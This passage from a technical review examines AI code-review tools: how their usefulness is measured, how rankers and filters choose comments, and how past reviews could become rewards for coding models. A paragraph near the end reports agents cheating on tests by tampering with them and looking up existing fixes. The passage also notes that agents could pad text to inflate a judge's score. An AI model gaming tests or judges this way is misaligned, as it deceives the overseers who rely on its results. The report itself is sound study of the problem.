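Some other companies report much higher rates, but they count different things. DoorDash, a food delivery company, reports that engineers changed their code after 60.2% of the settled findings that its AI reviewer rated high or critical in severity. The AI wrote these comments, and the figure doesn't depend on who wrote the fix, so it mainly measures whether the comments were worth acting on.

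*An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements Based on Stack Overflow* (2025) reports that B-Assist, a program repair tool at Bloomberg, had an acceptance rate of 74.56%. B-Assist shows suggested patches within active pull requests to the engineers who know the code best, which the study says strongly favours acceptance. The study doesn't describe the patches as responses to reviewers' comments.

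Alenezi cites a third high figure, from the appliance maker Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) finds that recent industrial studies of AI review differ mainly in what they count as evidence of usefulness, such as applied edits, later code changes or the time taken to close a thread.

Some of these measures can be badly wrong. Alenezi tested a rule that marks a comment as resolved once the commented lines have changed. The rule wrongly marked the comment as resolved in 72.9% of the program versions that still had the fault. The programs were small and artificial, so the error rate in real reviews could be very different, but the result is a good reason to check the code before counting a comment as resolved.

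Newer tools automate both the review comment and the fix. Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026) describes how Devin, the company's coding agent, fixes code in response to comments from review bots. Cognition says its own pull requests now have far fewer bugs. A team that mines such threads for training data will need to know which comments and edits came from people, because an agent's edit in response to a bot's comment is not evidence that a programmer agreed with either.

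## Models trained to write and rank review comments

Comment generation reverses the task of Google's and Meta's tools, which resolve requests that somebody has already made. The model receives only a code change and writes the review comment itself, so it has to determine whether anything is wrong and whether the problem is worth the code author's time.

### One change, many valid comments

The first version of `average_score`, which returns `sum(scores) / len(scores)`, could have drawn several reasonable comments. A reviewer might point out that it fails on an empty list, ask for a test or a line of documentation, or suggest the `mean` function from Python's standard library. The archive contains only the one comment that this reviewer wrote.

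Google's team ran into this problem with AutoCommenter, which comments on breaches of coding guidelines. In their data, 85% of the files had exactly one comment citing a guideline, but when they read the model's "incorrect" predictions, they found that several such comments were typically possible. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* explains that reviewers may raise a point without citing the guideline, or mention a repeated problem once and expect the code's author to fix it everywhere. Reviewers also don't know every rule, and they choose to let some breaches pass.

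The software company Atlassian tested its reviewing tool on changes from 1,468 old pull requests, and only 4% of the tool's comments matched a human comment (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *RovoDev Code Reviewer*). A generated comment counted as a match if it was within ten lines of a human comment and a language model judged the two highly similar in meaning. This criterion is more generous than BLEU because the wording could differ completely.

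The paper also reports that 40% didn't match. The two figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because both are shares of all the comments generated before filtering. If so, about 9% of the comments that passed the filters matched a human one. In live use, authors changed the code after 38.7% of the tool's comments, so even a good similarity score would probably have marked most of those comments as failures.

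### Generation, retrieval and ranking

The most direct method is to fine-tune a model on old changes and their comments, so that it assigns higher probability to the words human reviewers used. The model then reviews new code by writing a comment one word at a time, usually favouring the most probable next word.

This procedure tends to produce bland comments. Suppose 100 reviewers looked at `average_score`. Thirty reported the crash, each in different words, and ten wrote "Please add a docstring" (Python's form of documentation). The crash is the more common concern, but the docstring request is the most common sentence, so a model that searches for the most probable comment will output that request. A question such as "What is the purpose of this line?" is also probable, because it fits almost any code. Liu and colleagues got that question from a model trained on unfiltered comments.

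CommentFinder uses retrieval, which reuses the comment that the most similar old code received instead of writing a new one. People wrote these comments, so they are usually fluent and specific, but they may not apply to the new code, even when it closely resembles the old. For example, the repaired version of `average_score` shares most of its text with the faulty version, so retrieval could easily return "This fails if the list is empty" for code that already checks for an empty list.

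Newer systems combine the two methods by retrieving old comments as examples for a language model, which then writes its own. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues decided against this for Atlassian because new projects have little history to search and searching customers' code could put their privacy at risk.

Ranking starts with several candidate comments, which any model can write. A second model scores each candidate on how likely it is to make the author change the code, and the tool posts those that score above a cut-off. The second model learns from earlier comments and whether the author acted on them, so two very different comments on the same change can both be good examples if the author acted on both.

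A ranker can only choose among the comments it receives, so if no candidate mentions the empty list, the ranker can't add that point. It also needs a record of outcomes, which a company gets only after it has posted many comments, including bad ones.

### AutoCommenter

Google reduced the problem of varied wording by having the model predict which guideline the code breaks. During review, experienced programmers called readability mentors teach colleagues the conventions of a programming language. They often end a comment with a link to the relevant document. The team collected human comments containing such links and turned them into about 800,000 training examples, which were part of a larger training set that also covered comment resolution.

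The model receives a source file and outputs a position and a link. One of the paper's examples is in the Go language:

```go
// Return a sum
func Add(value1, value2 int) int {
	return value1 + value2
}
```

By convention, a comment describing a Go function starts with the function's name, as in "Add returns a sum". When a comment breaks this rule, the model should output the function's position and a link to the relevant part of the Go documentation. The developer sees a short summary of the guideline next to the link. Two mentors who explained the rule in different words would have produced the same training target, so exact match is a more sensible measure here than for free text.

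At first the tool showed only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.98. The team checked several hundred predictions, and around 80% of those below the cut-off were also correct. Confidence scores were higher for some guidelines than for others, whether or not the predictions were right, so the team set a separate cut-off for each guideline. They also hid the 80% of comments that were on unchanged lines. This left comments on only 1.3% of changed files. Having the model consider four possible outputs instead of one raised the share to 3.9%.

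Users could rate a comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and reviewers could also click "Please fix" to endorse it. Among about 3,000 volunteers, the share of positive ratings levelled off at around 54%. The team then asked 15 other developers to judge about 370 of the rated comments without seeing the original ratings, and these developers found 60% of them useful.

The bad comments clustered around certain guidelines. One recommends the C++ function `push_back` over `emplace_back` when both do the same thing, but the model also applied it when `emplace_back` was the right choice. Other comments were correct but hardly worth making, such as those about a missing full stop. Hiding comments on 17 guidelines would have raised the positive share from 54% to 66% by users' ratings, and from 60% to 74% by the developers' judgments. The team hid five more and rewrote the summaries of the guidelines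 that appeared most often, and the positive share eventually passed 80%.

Much of this improvement came from dropping topics, so the ratings don't show that the model became better at reading code. They also cover only about 10% of the comments in the review tool, since most people didn't click anything.

To learn about the rest, the team compared 6,000 pairs of file versions, one from when the tool commented and one from when the code was merged. In half of the pairs, the model no longer made the comment on the merged version. The team read 40 of these pairs and found that the author had fixed the problem in 80%, which gives an estimated resolution rate of 40%. Because the team read only 40 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 33% to 45%.

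Google also ran an experiment in which about half of its developers had the tool. The tool did not significantly change how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them, or how many rounds they went through. Developers with the tool wrote code slightly faster, possibly because they had to look up documentation less often.

Google had changed its advice on importing certain names in Python in early 2022, but the training data still contained comments enforcing the old rule. Users complained within days. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team wrote filters to suppress the outdated comments.

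### Atlassian's ranker

Atlassian's tool comments on pull requests in Bitbucket, the company's code-hosting service. A general language model without fine-tuning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time of the study) writes the comments. Its prompt contains the change, the pull request's description, the related task from the company's issue tracker, and review guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, discards comments that don't fit the code. The ranker then selects which of the remaining comments to post.

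In an undated post about the ranker, Atlassian says it fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small open-source language model, on more than 53,000 AI-written comments from reviews by its own staff. Each comment's label recorded whether the code's author later changed the commented line. The ranker scores each comment from 0 to 1 using only its text. Atlassian chose the cut-off score by testing different values on live reviews.

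The first version of Atlassian's tool learned from about 10,000 comments in a limited number of projects. Authors changed the code after about 40% of the comments it let through. When Atlassian extended the tool to all of its projects, the rate fell to about 33%. Retraining on the larger, more varied set of comments brought it back to about 40%.

That recovery is good evidence that a ranker needs data from the projects where it will be used. The post doesn't give the tool's rate without a ranker, so it doesn't show how much the ranker adds. Atlassian credits the two versions with raising the rate to between 40% and 45%, close to the 45% for comments by its engineers. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report similar rates for one week in July 2025, 38.7% for the tool and 44.45% for people.

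Similar rates of code changes don't imply that the tool's comments are as good as people's. People also use review comments to ask questions and discuss plans, so some of their comments aren't meant to change the code. The tool's comments have already been filtered to select those likely to lead to a change.

The ranker kept working when Atlassian replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that writes comments, although it was trained only on GPT-4o's comments. This makes the ranker easier to maintain and suggests that it has learned which kinds of request code authors act on. Since its input doesn't include the code, it would give "This fails if the list is empty" the same score whether or not the function already checked for an empty list. Atlassian relies on GPT-4o-mini to catch that mistake.

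Retraining may also preserve the ranker's mistakes. If the first version hid most comments about, say, slow database queries, few authors could have acted on one, and the next version's training data would contain little evidence that such comments are useful. Posting a small random sample of the low-scoring comments would help, but it would annoy some authors.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also credit the whole tool with faster reviews. Pull requests with comments from the tool took a median of 14.35 hours from creation to completion, compared with 20.73 hours for those without, and drew 36% fewer human comments. But the tool determined which pull requests received comments, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of change. In a second analysis, both measures also fell across the company after the tool's release. That is better evidence, but other changes around the same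 time could have contributed. Google randomly assigned developers in its experiment with AutoCommenter and found no such effect, although AutoCommenter covers a much narrower range of problems.

### What a changed line measures

The ranker's label is based on the assumption that a code author who changes the commented line found the comment useful. In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same rule to 4,000 AI-written comments at Atlassian. Code authors changed the exact line after 43.3% of comments on readability, 41.9% of those on bugs, 36.2% of those on maintainability and 28.6% of those on design.

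The difference between readability and bugs is small enough to be chance. The low rate for design is more interesting, and Goldman and colleagues suggest that such comments require deeper understanding and broader changes. The rule itself probably contributes too. Renaming a badly named variable always changes the line where it appears, but an author might answer a comment about design by moving a check into another file. The commented line would then stay the same, and the comment would count as ignored. (The categories are also rough, since the model that assigned them agreed only moderately with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.42.)

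The opposite error occurs when an author changes the line for an unrelated reason or tries to fix the problem and fails. In Alenezi's artificial programs, a similar rule wrongly counted most of the remaining faults as resolved.

Even when the author does exactly what the comment asks, the label mixes the value of the comment with the effort of complying. An author may add a missing full stop just to finish the review, because adding it takes a few seconds and arguing about it takes longer. A sound comment about how two services share data could require a week's work, so an author with a deadline may leave it for later. A ranker trained on these outcomes will learn to rank the comment about the full stop higher.

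### Responses to AI reviewers

Two 2026 studies of open-source projects on GitHub use other signs of approval. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,791 comments by AI reviewers in 342 Python projects. It counts a comment as resolved if somebody marked its thread as resolved. By this measure, 72.9% of Copilot's comments were resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

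In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, another AI reviewer. A language model classified 36.4% of the 31,073 replies as accepting the suggestion, 7.3% as starting a discussion with colleagues and 56.3% as rejecting it.

The table compares rates for comments about functional faults and comments about readability and maintainability. The figures for Cynthia and colleagues are calculated from their counts of useful comments, which exclude threads resolved only by an AI agent and include some open threads where the developer reported a fix.

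| Study | What counts as success | Faults in how the code works | Reading and maintaining the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | The author changed the commented line | 41.9% | 28.6–43.3%, depending on the type |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the thread resolved or reported a fix | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | A reply accepted the suggestion | 36.5% | 35.8% |

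The rates seem to depend more on the choice of measure than on the type of comment, though the tools and projects also differ. Counting threads marked as resolved gives the highest rates, unsurprisingly, since marking a thread takes one click and doesn't require any change to the code.

Threads can also stay open after the author has fixed the problem. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them (24%), the developer had accepted the comment, often with a reply such as "Fixed" or "Done". In another 112, the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was wrong.

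The CodeRabbit figures have the opposite bias. The tool had written 332,693 comments in the projects studied, and more than 90% got no reply. Bosu and colleagues found that review comments at Microsoft were more often useful when the code's author didn't reply. If developers treat CodeRabbit the same way, the true rejection rate is well below 56.3%.

According to Lin and colleagues, 43.3% of the rejected comments reported a problem that didn't exist, and another 42% were valid but didn't suit the developer's plans or taste. For example, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a function, and the developer answered that the code was a prototype and didn't need any. A label that records only "rejected" doesn't distinguish this comment from a false alarm.

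There is also some evidence that easy requests succeed more often. Cynthia and colleagues found that comments with a ready-made edit succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those without. A small group of comments that gave no explanation had the highest rate, 83.7%. Most of the successful ones were about documentation, layout or names, where the request is usually obvious.

However, the features they measured, including length, clarity and type of explanation, predicted success only slightly better than guessing. Their model scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranker that reads the full text may do better, but an author's response probably depends a lot on factors outside the comment.

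### Filters trained on developers' reactions

Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could predict rejections before the developer sees the comment. GPT-5.1, without training on the task, identified at most 15% of the comments that developers rejected. A much smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on the other replies, identified 87% of them, with a precision of 68% and an F1 score of 0.76.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because a filter that blocks every comment would have an F1 score of 0.72 if 56.3% of comments are rejections. At that rejection rate, the fine-tuned model would block about half of the comments that developers had accepted or discussed. The model could help order comments by priority, but it is too inaccurate to use for deleting them.

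In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to clean the feedback before training on it. Their data comes from a large internet company where developers can accept, reject or ignore an AI reviewer's comments. They note that developers under deadline ignore most comments, including some they should accept. Unlike Atlassian's, their definition of a bad comment includes correct suggestions that take more effort than they are worth, such as trivial name changes.

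The method needs a small set of comments that experienced engineers have judged by hand. The team built six training sets, all with rejected comments as the bad examples. The good examples were accepted comments, with ignored ones making up 0% to 50% of the total. A model trained on more of the ignored comments is less likely to label a comment bad. The team trained one model on each set and used the engineers' judgments to choose the best combination of models. They then used that combination to relabel all 74,876 comments and trained the final filter on the new labels.

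They tested it on 500 good and 500 bad comments, again judged by engineers:

| Filter | Bad comments blocked | Good comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original feedback | 365 (73.0%) | 174 (34.8%) |
| Trained on the relabelled feedback | 241 (48.2%) | 65 (13.0%) |

The filter trained on the cleaned data was much more cautious. It blocked 109 fewer good comments but let through 124 more bad ones. Yu and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a blocked comment might have reported a serious fault. They don't report trying a stricter cut-off on the first filter, which would also have made it more cautious, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from cleaner labels.

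In one version, the relabelling turned about 84% of the ignored comments and 70% of the rejected ones into good examples. Yu and colleagues conclude that silence often means the developer accepted the comment or found it correct but trivial. That may be true, but these percentages are weak evidence for it, because the models had learned from ignored comments labelled as good, and this version called a comment bad only if every chosen model agreed. When only a majority had to agree, the share of rejected comments relabelled as good fell from 70% to 56%.

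The engineers' judgments are more reliable than either set of labels, and the method needs few of them. With only 100 judged comments to guide the cleaning, the filter blocked 15.8% of the good comments and 50.8% of the bad ones, almost the same result as with 1,000. Atlassian could use a similar sample to check how many of the comments its ranker hides are ones that engineers would have wanted to see.

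## Turning past reviews into a reward for coding models

Atlassian's ranker scores review comments. A model that scored code the same way could help train coding models, but learning to score code is a different problem from learning to imitate old edits.

Fine-tuning on the invented exchange makes only the author's answer more likely. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody gave, such as code that returns zero or crashes in a new way. In reinforcement learning, those scores determine which of a coding model's own solutions become more likely.

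Errors in a reward model's score do more damage than errors in a fine-tuning example. A wrong edit in the review archive is one bad example among thousands, but if a reward model overrates some kind of bad code, training will produce more and more of it. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that training widens the gap between any such score and what people want.

Researchers can use stored reviews to score code in three ways. They can train a model on pairs of code versions, measure how similar new code is to what people wrote, or turn comments into written criteria that a judging model checks.

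### Preference pairs

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same task, with a label for the better one. A review supplies such a pair if we assume that the revised code (C2) is better than the submitted code (C1). *CodeScaler* (2026), which trains a reward model on programming problems, uses the standard Bradley-Terry formula. Applied to reviews, with r for the model's score, it is:

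P(C2 preferred to C1) = σ(r(C2) − r(C1))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Training reduces the loss, −ln P. Suppose the model scores the repaired `average_score` at 1.2 and the original at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37.

| r(C2) | r(C1) | Difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
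| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

Each training step pushes the two scores apart with a force proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.31 in the top row and 0.69 in the bottom row. This makes wrong labels especially harmful. If the author's revision made the code worse and the model correctly scores it 0.8 lower, the pair pushes the model in the wrong direction more than twice as hard as a correctly labelled pair with the same gap pushes it in the right one. Such pairs probably aren't rare, since Tufano, Dabić and colleagues found that authors' revisions don't always do what the comment asked.

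Pairs have an advantage over merge labels. Both versions in a pair have the same author, project and task, so the model can't do well by learning whose code gets approved. Merge labels also don't show how much help the author needed. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* that 15.4% of the merged pull requests by AI agents in their data required feedback or direct commits from a reviewer.

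### Shortcuts and controls

C2 always comes later than C1, and it is often longer because reviewers ask for checks, tests and documentation. A model could use these differences to label most pairs correctly without learning anything about quality.

| Shortcut | How the pairs teach it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer code is better | Many requests add lines | Choose pairs so that C2 is shorter about as often as it is longer, and report accuracy for each group |
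| Later code is better | C2 may contain newer function names or unrelated updates | Add pairs in which the later version was worse, such as changes that the team rolled back |
| Tidy code is better | Authors delete debugging output and reminders before resubmitting | Delete these from both versions |
| Code that repeats the comment's words is better | Authors copy names that the reviewer suggested | Give the model a comment from another change and check that its preference weakens |

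An easy way to check whether shortcuts matter is to compare the reward model with a tiny classifier trained on features such as length, as Heumüller and Ortmeier did for change quality.

Developers can also penalize length directly. *BoostAPR* (2026), a program repair system, lowers the reward as the edit gets larger, up to a limit. This discourages bloated patches, but a strong penalty would favour the version of `average_score` that crashes, because it is two lines shorter. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* warns that a filter based on code size and complexity would penalize added error handling that human validators judged a real improvement. Balancing the pairs is safer because it removes the evidence for the shortcut without assuming that short code is good.

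### Evidence from commits

The largest open collection of code preferences, built by Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) in *Themis*, has more than 350,000 pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. It comes partly from commits, not review comments. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) had already made preference pairs from the code before and after a commit, using a language model to state the criterion by which the new version was better.

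The GitHub pairs came from commits that changed a single file, belonged to merged pull requests, and had not been reverted. Several language models then helped remove commits with mixed or unclear purposes. This is useful because a model could otherwise learn to use unrelated edits in C2 as a shortcut. Other pairs came from programming contests and from AI-written code with deliberately inserted bugs.

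The team tested the resulting reward models on about 8,900 other pairs. The GitHub test pairs came from different projects and later dates than those in the training data. The table shows how often each model ranked the better version higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Average | Correctness | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B, the best existing model on average | 81.2% | 87.7% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
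| Themis, 32 billion parameters | 91.8% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis, 8 billion | 89.8% | 91.8% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| The same, trained only on correctness pairs | 78.6% | 90.3% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, trained only on readability pairs | 72.0% | 76.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |

The model trained only on correctness does almost as well on correctness as the full 8-billion-parameter model but is poor at readability. Training on correctness evidently does little to improve performance on readability. However, the model trained only on readability scored just 71.1% on readability, so mixing the criteria also helps.

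Part of Themis's lead over older models may come from the test set, which the team built partly with the same procedure as the training data. It would help to know how often the longer version is the right answer.

Paul and colleagues also tested their models on pairs in which someone had altered the code to fool a judge. The largest Themis model was right on 81–83% of these and the 8-billion-parameter model on 72–75%. Those are good results compared with other reward models, but reinforcement learning would in effect search for the remaining weaknesses. In the team's tests, the models ranked finished solutions, which is much less likely to expose those weaknesses.

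Review comments could improve on commits because they state what was wrong with C1. A comment such as "This fails if the list is empty" could serve as the criterion for its pair, so a language model wouldn't have to guess one afterwards. Stating the criterion seems to help, since the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.9% when Paul and colleagues trained it without criteria in its prompts.

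### Similarity to what people wrote

A simpler reward needs no trained scorer. *SWE-RL* (2025) scores a model's patch from 0 to 1 by how similar its text is to the human-written patch, and uses that score as the reward. The same method would work for the edit that followed a review comment. In a variant that rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because the model hardly ever reproduced the human patch. The graded reward led to better repairs.

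The weakness is that small differences in text can be large differences in behaviour. Suppose the reward is twice the number of matching words and symbols, in order, divided by the total number in both edits. For the check that the author added to `average_score`, it would give these scores:

| Added code | What the function does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `if not scores: return None` | Returns None for an empty list (the human edit) | 1.00 |
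| `if scores: return None` | Crashes on an empty list and returns None for all others | 0.91 |
| `if len(scores) == 0: return None` | Returns None for an empty list | 0.63 |
| `if not scores: raise ValueError("no scores")` | Stops with a clear error on an empty list | 0.53 |

The useless function in the second row scores far higher than the correct one in the third, and a correct fix in the calling code would score about zero. Using this score to evaluate a model only gives a misleading result, but using it as a reward trains the model to prefer the useless function.

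*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares two rewards, text similarity and a language model's judgment of whether two patches mean the same thing. Training with the language model's judgment produced better repairs. Setting all text-similarity rewards below 0.5 to zero also helped, which suggests that low scores don't reliably separate good alternatives from failures. But the cut-off wouldn't catch the broken function in the table. A language model probably would, though it might still mark down the version that raises an error, because it differs in meaning from the human edit.

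*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to mined reviews to train a model that writes review comments rather than code. One reward measures how close a comment's meaning is to the human reviewer's. Another measures how much the comment helps a second model edit the code. Both rewards improved during training, but this doesn't prove that the model became a better reviewer, since a comment that dictates a trivial edit is also easy for the second model to carry out.

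Some newer work does not use past reviewers' judgments. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes 8,400 preference pairs made from AI-written reviews of 5,000 diffs. The preferences come from another language model's scores of the issues in those reviews.

### Turning comments into criteria

The reviewer's comment about the empty list applies to one function. Before a judging model can use it on other code, someone has to restate it as a criterion, perhaps "A function that averages a list must return None when the list is empty." The model then checks new code against this and other criteria, and the share of criteria met can serve as the code's score.

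This criterion loses some of the comment's meaning. The reviewer asked a question and might have accepted an error message, but the criterion rules that out. The request also depended on what the program does with the average. In a payroll system, returning None could hide a missing file, so stopping would be safer. A broader criterion, "Functions must handle empty input", would fit the original exchange equally well but would also require pointless checks in thousands of functions that never receive empty input.

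*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* examines this process in Kleene, a review tool at the Japanese company GA technologies. Kleene turns past comments into rules and is designed to keep only those a model can't already write on its own. In 974 recorded tests, the model failed to reproduce 627 of the human comments (64%) in up to three attempts. This is fair evidence that old reviews contain knowledge a general model lacks, although earlier stages had removed many of the less valuable comments.

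A language model then drafts a rule and rewrites it until a reviewing model, following the rule, comments on both the original change and an invented example. The procedure keeps the most general wording that passes. It never checks whether the reviewing model also comments on code that is fine.

The researchers traced 12 rules back to the original threads. Later comments had relied on 56 distinct clauses from these rules, and only two of the clauses appeared explicitly in a thread. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and 16 had no counterpart at all. In one thread, a reviewer suggested a minimum and maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The rule added an argument about costs that grow with the number of elements, and two months later Kleene used that argument to object to an error notification inside a loop. The objection may have been sensible,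 but no reviewer had made it. (The 12 rules weren't a random sample, so the proportions may be different for other rules.)

The researchers also built 20 code changes around five rules and gave a reviewing model the rule, the unedited thread or neither. Ten changes contained a problem the model should report. In the other ten, the rule didn't apply or one of its exceptions did, and the researchers listed requests the model shouldn't make.

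| Given to the model | Problems found (of 10) | Forbidden request, rule didn't apply (of 5) | Forbidden request, exception applied (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original thread | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The thread alone produced a gain of five problems, though the size of that gain is uncertain (95% interval 10 to 90 percentage points). One thread contained a single sentence asking a colleague to write "opportunity" in full, and from it the model learned to flag the abbreviated names `bk` and `phone_num`. Adding the rule gained two more problems, which could be chance. The researchers could also see the rules when they wrote the cases, which may have favoured the rules.

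The exceptions, where the usual advice would be wrong, are more worrying for anyone who wants to use past reviews as a reward. Given only the review thread, the model made a forbidden request in four of the five cases. People commenting on one change have no reason to list exceptions to their advice, and a coding model trained on such judgments would learn to follow the advice everywhere. The model did better with the extracted rules, but in two of the five cases the exception came from the rule's own text and the researchers couldn't confirm it from the code, so those two cases test only whether the model follows the rule.

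An agent can also write the criteria for scoring patches without drawing on reviews. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), it does this after reading the task description and exploring the project. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach and gives each criterion a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The judging model doesn't see the weights, so they can't influence its answers.

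The instructions for writing these criteria were improved using test results as feedback. This makes the criteria better at predicting whether code passes tests, but it may discourage criteria based on reviewers' objections to code that passes. For example, a criterion that lowers a working patch's score for duplicated logic would look like a mistake.

### Comparison with tests

A test shows what the code does when it runs. Calling `average_score([])` exposes the broken check immediately, even if the check looks almost identical to the human edit. Past comments can't establish that new code works, and a score learned from them is at best a good guess about whether it does. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, sensibly recommends using the results of running the code as the main reward for program repair whenever tests are available.

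Still, patches that pass the tests are often not good enough for maintainers to accept. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, examined AI agents' patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The Decoder reports that four developers reviewed 296 contributions and that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the rejection rate could be lower for current agents in normal use.

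*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists problems that a working patch may still have, including needless complexity, duplicated logic and fragile assumptions. Review comments can point out all of these. They can also record local conventions and maintainers' expectations, which *The Verification Horizon* names as parts of a task that the written instructions may omit. Much of what reviewers want is hard to express as program behaviour, which is probably why most of the tests that Zhang and colleagues made from comments checked the code's structure.

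Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that tests from pull requests can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. Rewarding similarity to the human edit has the same weakness to a greater degree.

Agents can cheat on tests too. The Qwen team found agents searching the project's history, tampering with tests and looking up existing fixes. The team added a check on task quality and monitored the agents' behaviour. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share they solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A reward based on comments would need similar monitoring, since an agent could add text that raises the judge's score without improving the code.

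The most promising use of past review comments is probably to choose among solutions that already pass their tests. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task. If two of four attempts pass, the four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The method then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a clean passing solution gets the same score as a messy one.

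*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) addresses this by grading the passing attempts and reinforcing the better ones more strongly. Compared with a simple pass-or-fail reward, the method improved pass rates later in training on one benchmark and reduced the steps and tokens agents used on two. Because the grades come from an AI grader, the result supports adding a quality score but not basing it on old reviews.

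None of these experiments isolates what historical review comments contribute to a reward for coding models. Kleene's comparison with and without a thread comes closest, but it tests a reviewing model on ten problems. A direct experiment would train three reward models on the same C1–C2 pairs, one with the real comments, one with comments shuffled between pairs, and one with no comments. Each model would then choose among patches that pass the tests, and maintainers would judge the chosen patches without knowing which model chose them. If the real comments did no better than the shuffled ones, any benefit would come from the edits rather than from what the reviewers wrote.

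## What the review record over-represents and leaves out

Most review comments aren't about whether the code works, so a model trained on them learns from far more requests to rename, document or reorganize code than reports of bugs. The comments also record few of the cases in which a reviewer missed a fault or an author was right to refuse a request.

### What comments are about

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) divides reviewers' findings into two main kinds. A functional defect may cause a failure when the program runs. An "evolvability" defect, which other studies call a maintainability problem, makes the code harder to understand or change, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. The researchers observed nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and collected the results of 23 student reviews.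 Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' concerned maintainability. The code's developers had tested it before review, which probably removed some functional defects.

Beller and colleagues used nearly the same categories to classify the edits made during review. In *Towards Automated Classification of Code Review Feedback to Support Analytics*, Turzo, Faysal and colleagues classified comments from Nova, a large open-source project, including those that led to no edit. Ben Sghaier and colleagues had a language model label every comment in the CodeReviewer data, allowing more than one label per comment.

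| Study | What it classified | Functional | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Findings at one company | 23% | 77% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Findings by students | 15% | 85% |
| Beller and colleagues | Edits in ConQAT, random sample | 19% | 81% |
| Beller and colleagues | Edits in ConQAT, 100 recent tasks | 25% | 75% |
| Beller and colleagues | Edits in GROMACS | 31% | 69% |
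| Turzo and colleagues | 1,828 comments in Nova | 13% | 54% |
| Ben Sghaier and colleagues | 176,613 comments in the CodeReviewer data | 19% (bug fixes) | 80% (refactoring) |

The Nova figures are lower because a third of the comments were discussion or false alarms. Without those, the split is 20% to 80%, in line with the rest. A newer benchmark, *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), reports a mix broadly similar to earlier datasets. The pattern is surprisingly stable across languages and organizations, even though *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* reports that finding defects remains the main motivation for review.

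Maintainability covers much more than style. In the company's reviews, 55% of the maintainability problems were structural, such as uncalled functions or code in the wrong module. About a third concerned documentation, which includes names, and roughly 10% concerned layout. Structural problems therefore made up about 42% of all genuine findings, and layout problems only about 8%.

Turzo and colleagues write that, in recent studies, four out of five comments were about style and minor points that automated tools can also find. This seems wrong, because one study they cite, by Beller and colleagues, has a maintainability category that includes reorganizing code and choosing a different solution. Automated tools can find some unused code, but they can't easily tell that a function duplicates one the team already has under another name.

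### How averaging favours common comments

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average loss over all training examples. For a dataset with two kinds of comment, this is:

average loss = (maintainability share × average maintainability loss) + (functional share × average functional loss)

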